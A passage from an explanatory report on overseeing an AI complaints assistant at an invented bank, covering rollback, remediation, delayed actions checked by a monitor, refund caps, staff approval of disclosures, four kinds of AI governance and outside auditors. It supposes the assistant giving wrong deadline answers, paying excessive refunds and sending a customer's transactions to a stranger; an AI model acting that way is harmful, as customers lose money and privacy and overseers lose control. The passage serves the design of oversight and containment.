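Version 152 had added an instruction for the assistant to settle any question about deadlines first. Neither this edit nor the note does much harm alone, but together they produce a wrong answer about 80% of the time. Rolling back to version 151 would nearly solve the problem, but the misleading note would remain in the store, and another edit could have the same effect. The bank should correct the note and then test version 152 again. Staff also need to check the other 38 complaints where the assistant read the note.

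### Undoing what the assistant did

A rollback restores the system but doesn't help the 12 customers. The bank has to contact them, reopen their claims and pay for any losses the delay caused. It should use the log to find them, because a customer who believes a deadline has passed may never complain.

Some actions are easier to undo if the bank waits before completing them. If every refund waits for an hour, which customers will hardly notice, staff who discover a fault can cancel the refunds still in the queue. The bank could delay emails too, though for less time if the customer is still in the conversation. A delay is useful only if the monitor checks the action during it. This check repeats, on a small scale, the review that the bank's three-week retraining step once allowed.

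Where the bank can't undo an action, it can limit the total loss. If the assistant paid £200 on every complaint, the bank would lose £200,000 a day even though each refund was within the cap. If valid refunds usually total £8,000 a day, the payment software could stop at £12,000 and pass further claims to staff, so a fault could cost at most £12,000 in refunds a day. On an unusually busy day, some customers with valid claims would have to wait.

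No such limit exists for private information. Once the assistant has sent a customer's transactions to a stranger, the bank can change the account number, but it can't make the stranger forget what they read. An employee should therefore approve any disclosure to a new address, even if such disclosures are a tiny share of the assistant's work.

### Who can act beyond the bank

The bank controls its assistant but not the model's training or the computers that run it. Goemans and colleagues describe four kinds of governance that could supplement checks on models. The bank examples below are invented.

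| Kind of governance | What it covers | At the invented bank | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A product built on a model | The bank tests and monitors its assistant | There are too many products to find the risky ones easily |
| Entity | An organisation's structure, incentives and internal rules | Someone outside the complaints team can order a halt | It can turn into box-ticking |
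| Agent | What agents may do, how people identify them and how they interact | Each action carries the assistant's identity | Tests of one agent may not reveal problems between several |
| Cloud | Use of rented computers | The cloud provider looks for signs of dangerous use | Privacy, law and cost |

System governance is the most useful of these for the bank, which knows its own refund policy and can see its logs. Goemans and colleagues would reserve more demanding safety work for products that make a model significantly more capable, such as advanced hacking agents. Cloud governance would do almost nothing about wrong refunds, because paying a refund takes no more computation than refusing it. Cloud governance might help identify someone using huge amounts of computation to search for software vulnerabilities, but Goemans and colleagues would want a second warning sign before anyone inspected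 that cloud customer's data. They also doubt that large-scale monitoring of content would be legal or commercially practical.

Entity governance includes deciding in advance who investigates when something goes wrong. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's incident plan, in which automatic monitoring, employees or users can report a problem, and a response team then works out its cause and extent and contains it. Such a plan would also suit a bank, since customers will notice some harm that the monitor misses.

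Critics may say that these ideas are premature and would produce an expensive patchwork of rules. Strict licensing could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that waiting until checks on models have clearly failed would leave nothing ready to replace them. The objection is strong against cloud monitoring, where the legal and technical problems are unsolved, but weak against asking a bank to keep logs and test its own halt switch, which it can do now at modest cost. Goemans and colleagues also recommend helping society withstand failures, because some risks will remain. For the bank's customers, that could mean an independent ombudsman who can overturn the bank's decisions.

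Companies may also overlook faults in their own safeguards. In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Such outside checks may become more common. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

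The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check. The commitments are voluntary, and each company will presumably choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing. Publishing the findings and limiting how many years an auditor can work for the same company could reduce it.

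The bank would learn little about its own instructions, notes and refund tool from an audit of the model's developer. The bank could hire someone to choose 50 past decisions at random and try to trace each one to the versions and notes behind it. The same person could plant a few harmful test cases and order a halt without warning the staff on duty.
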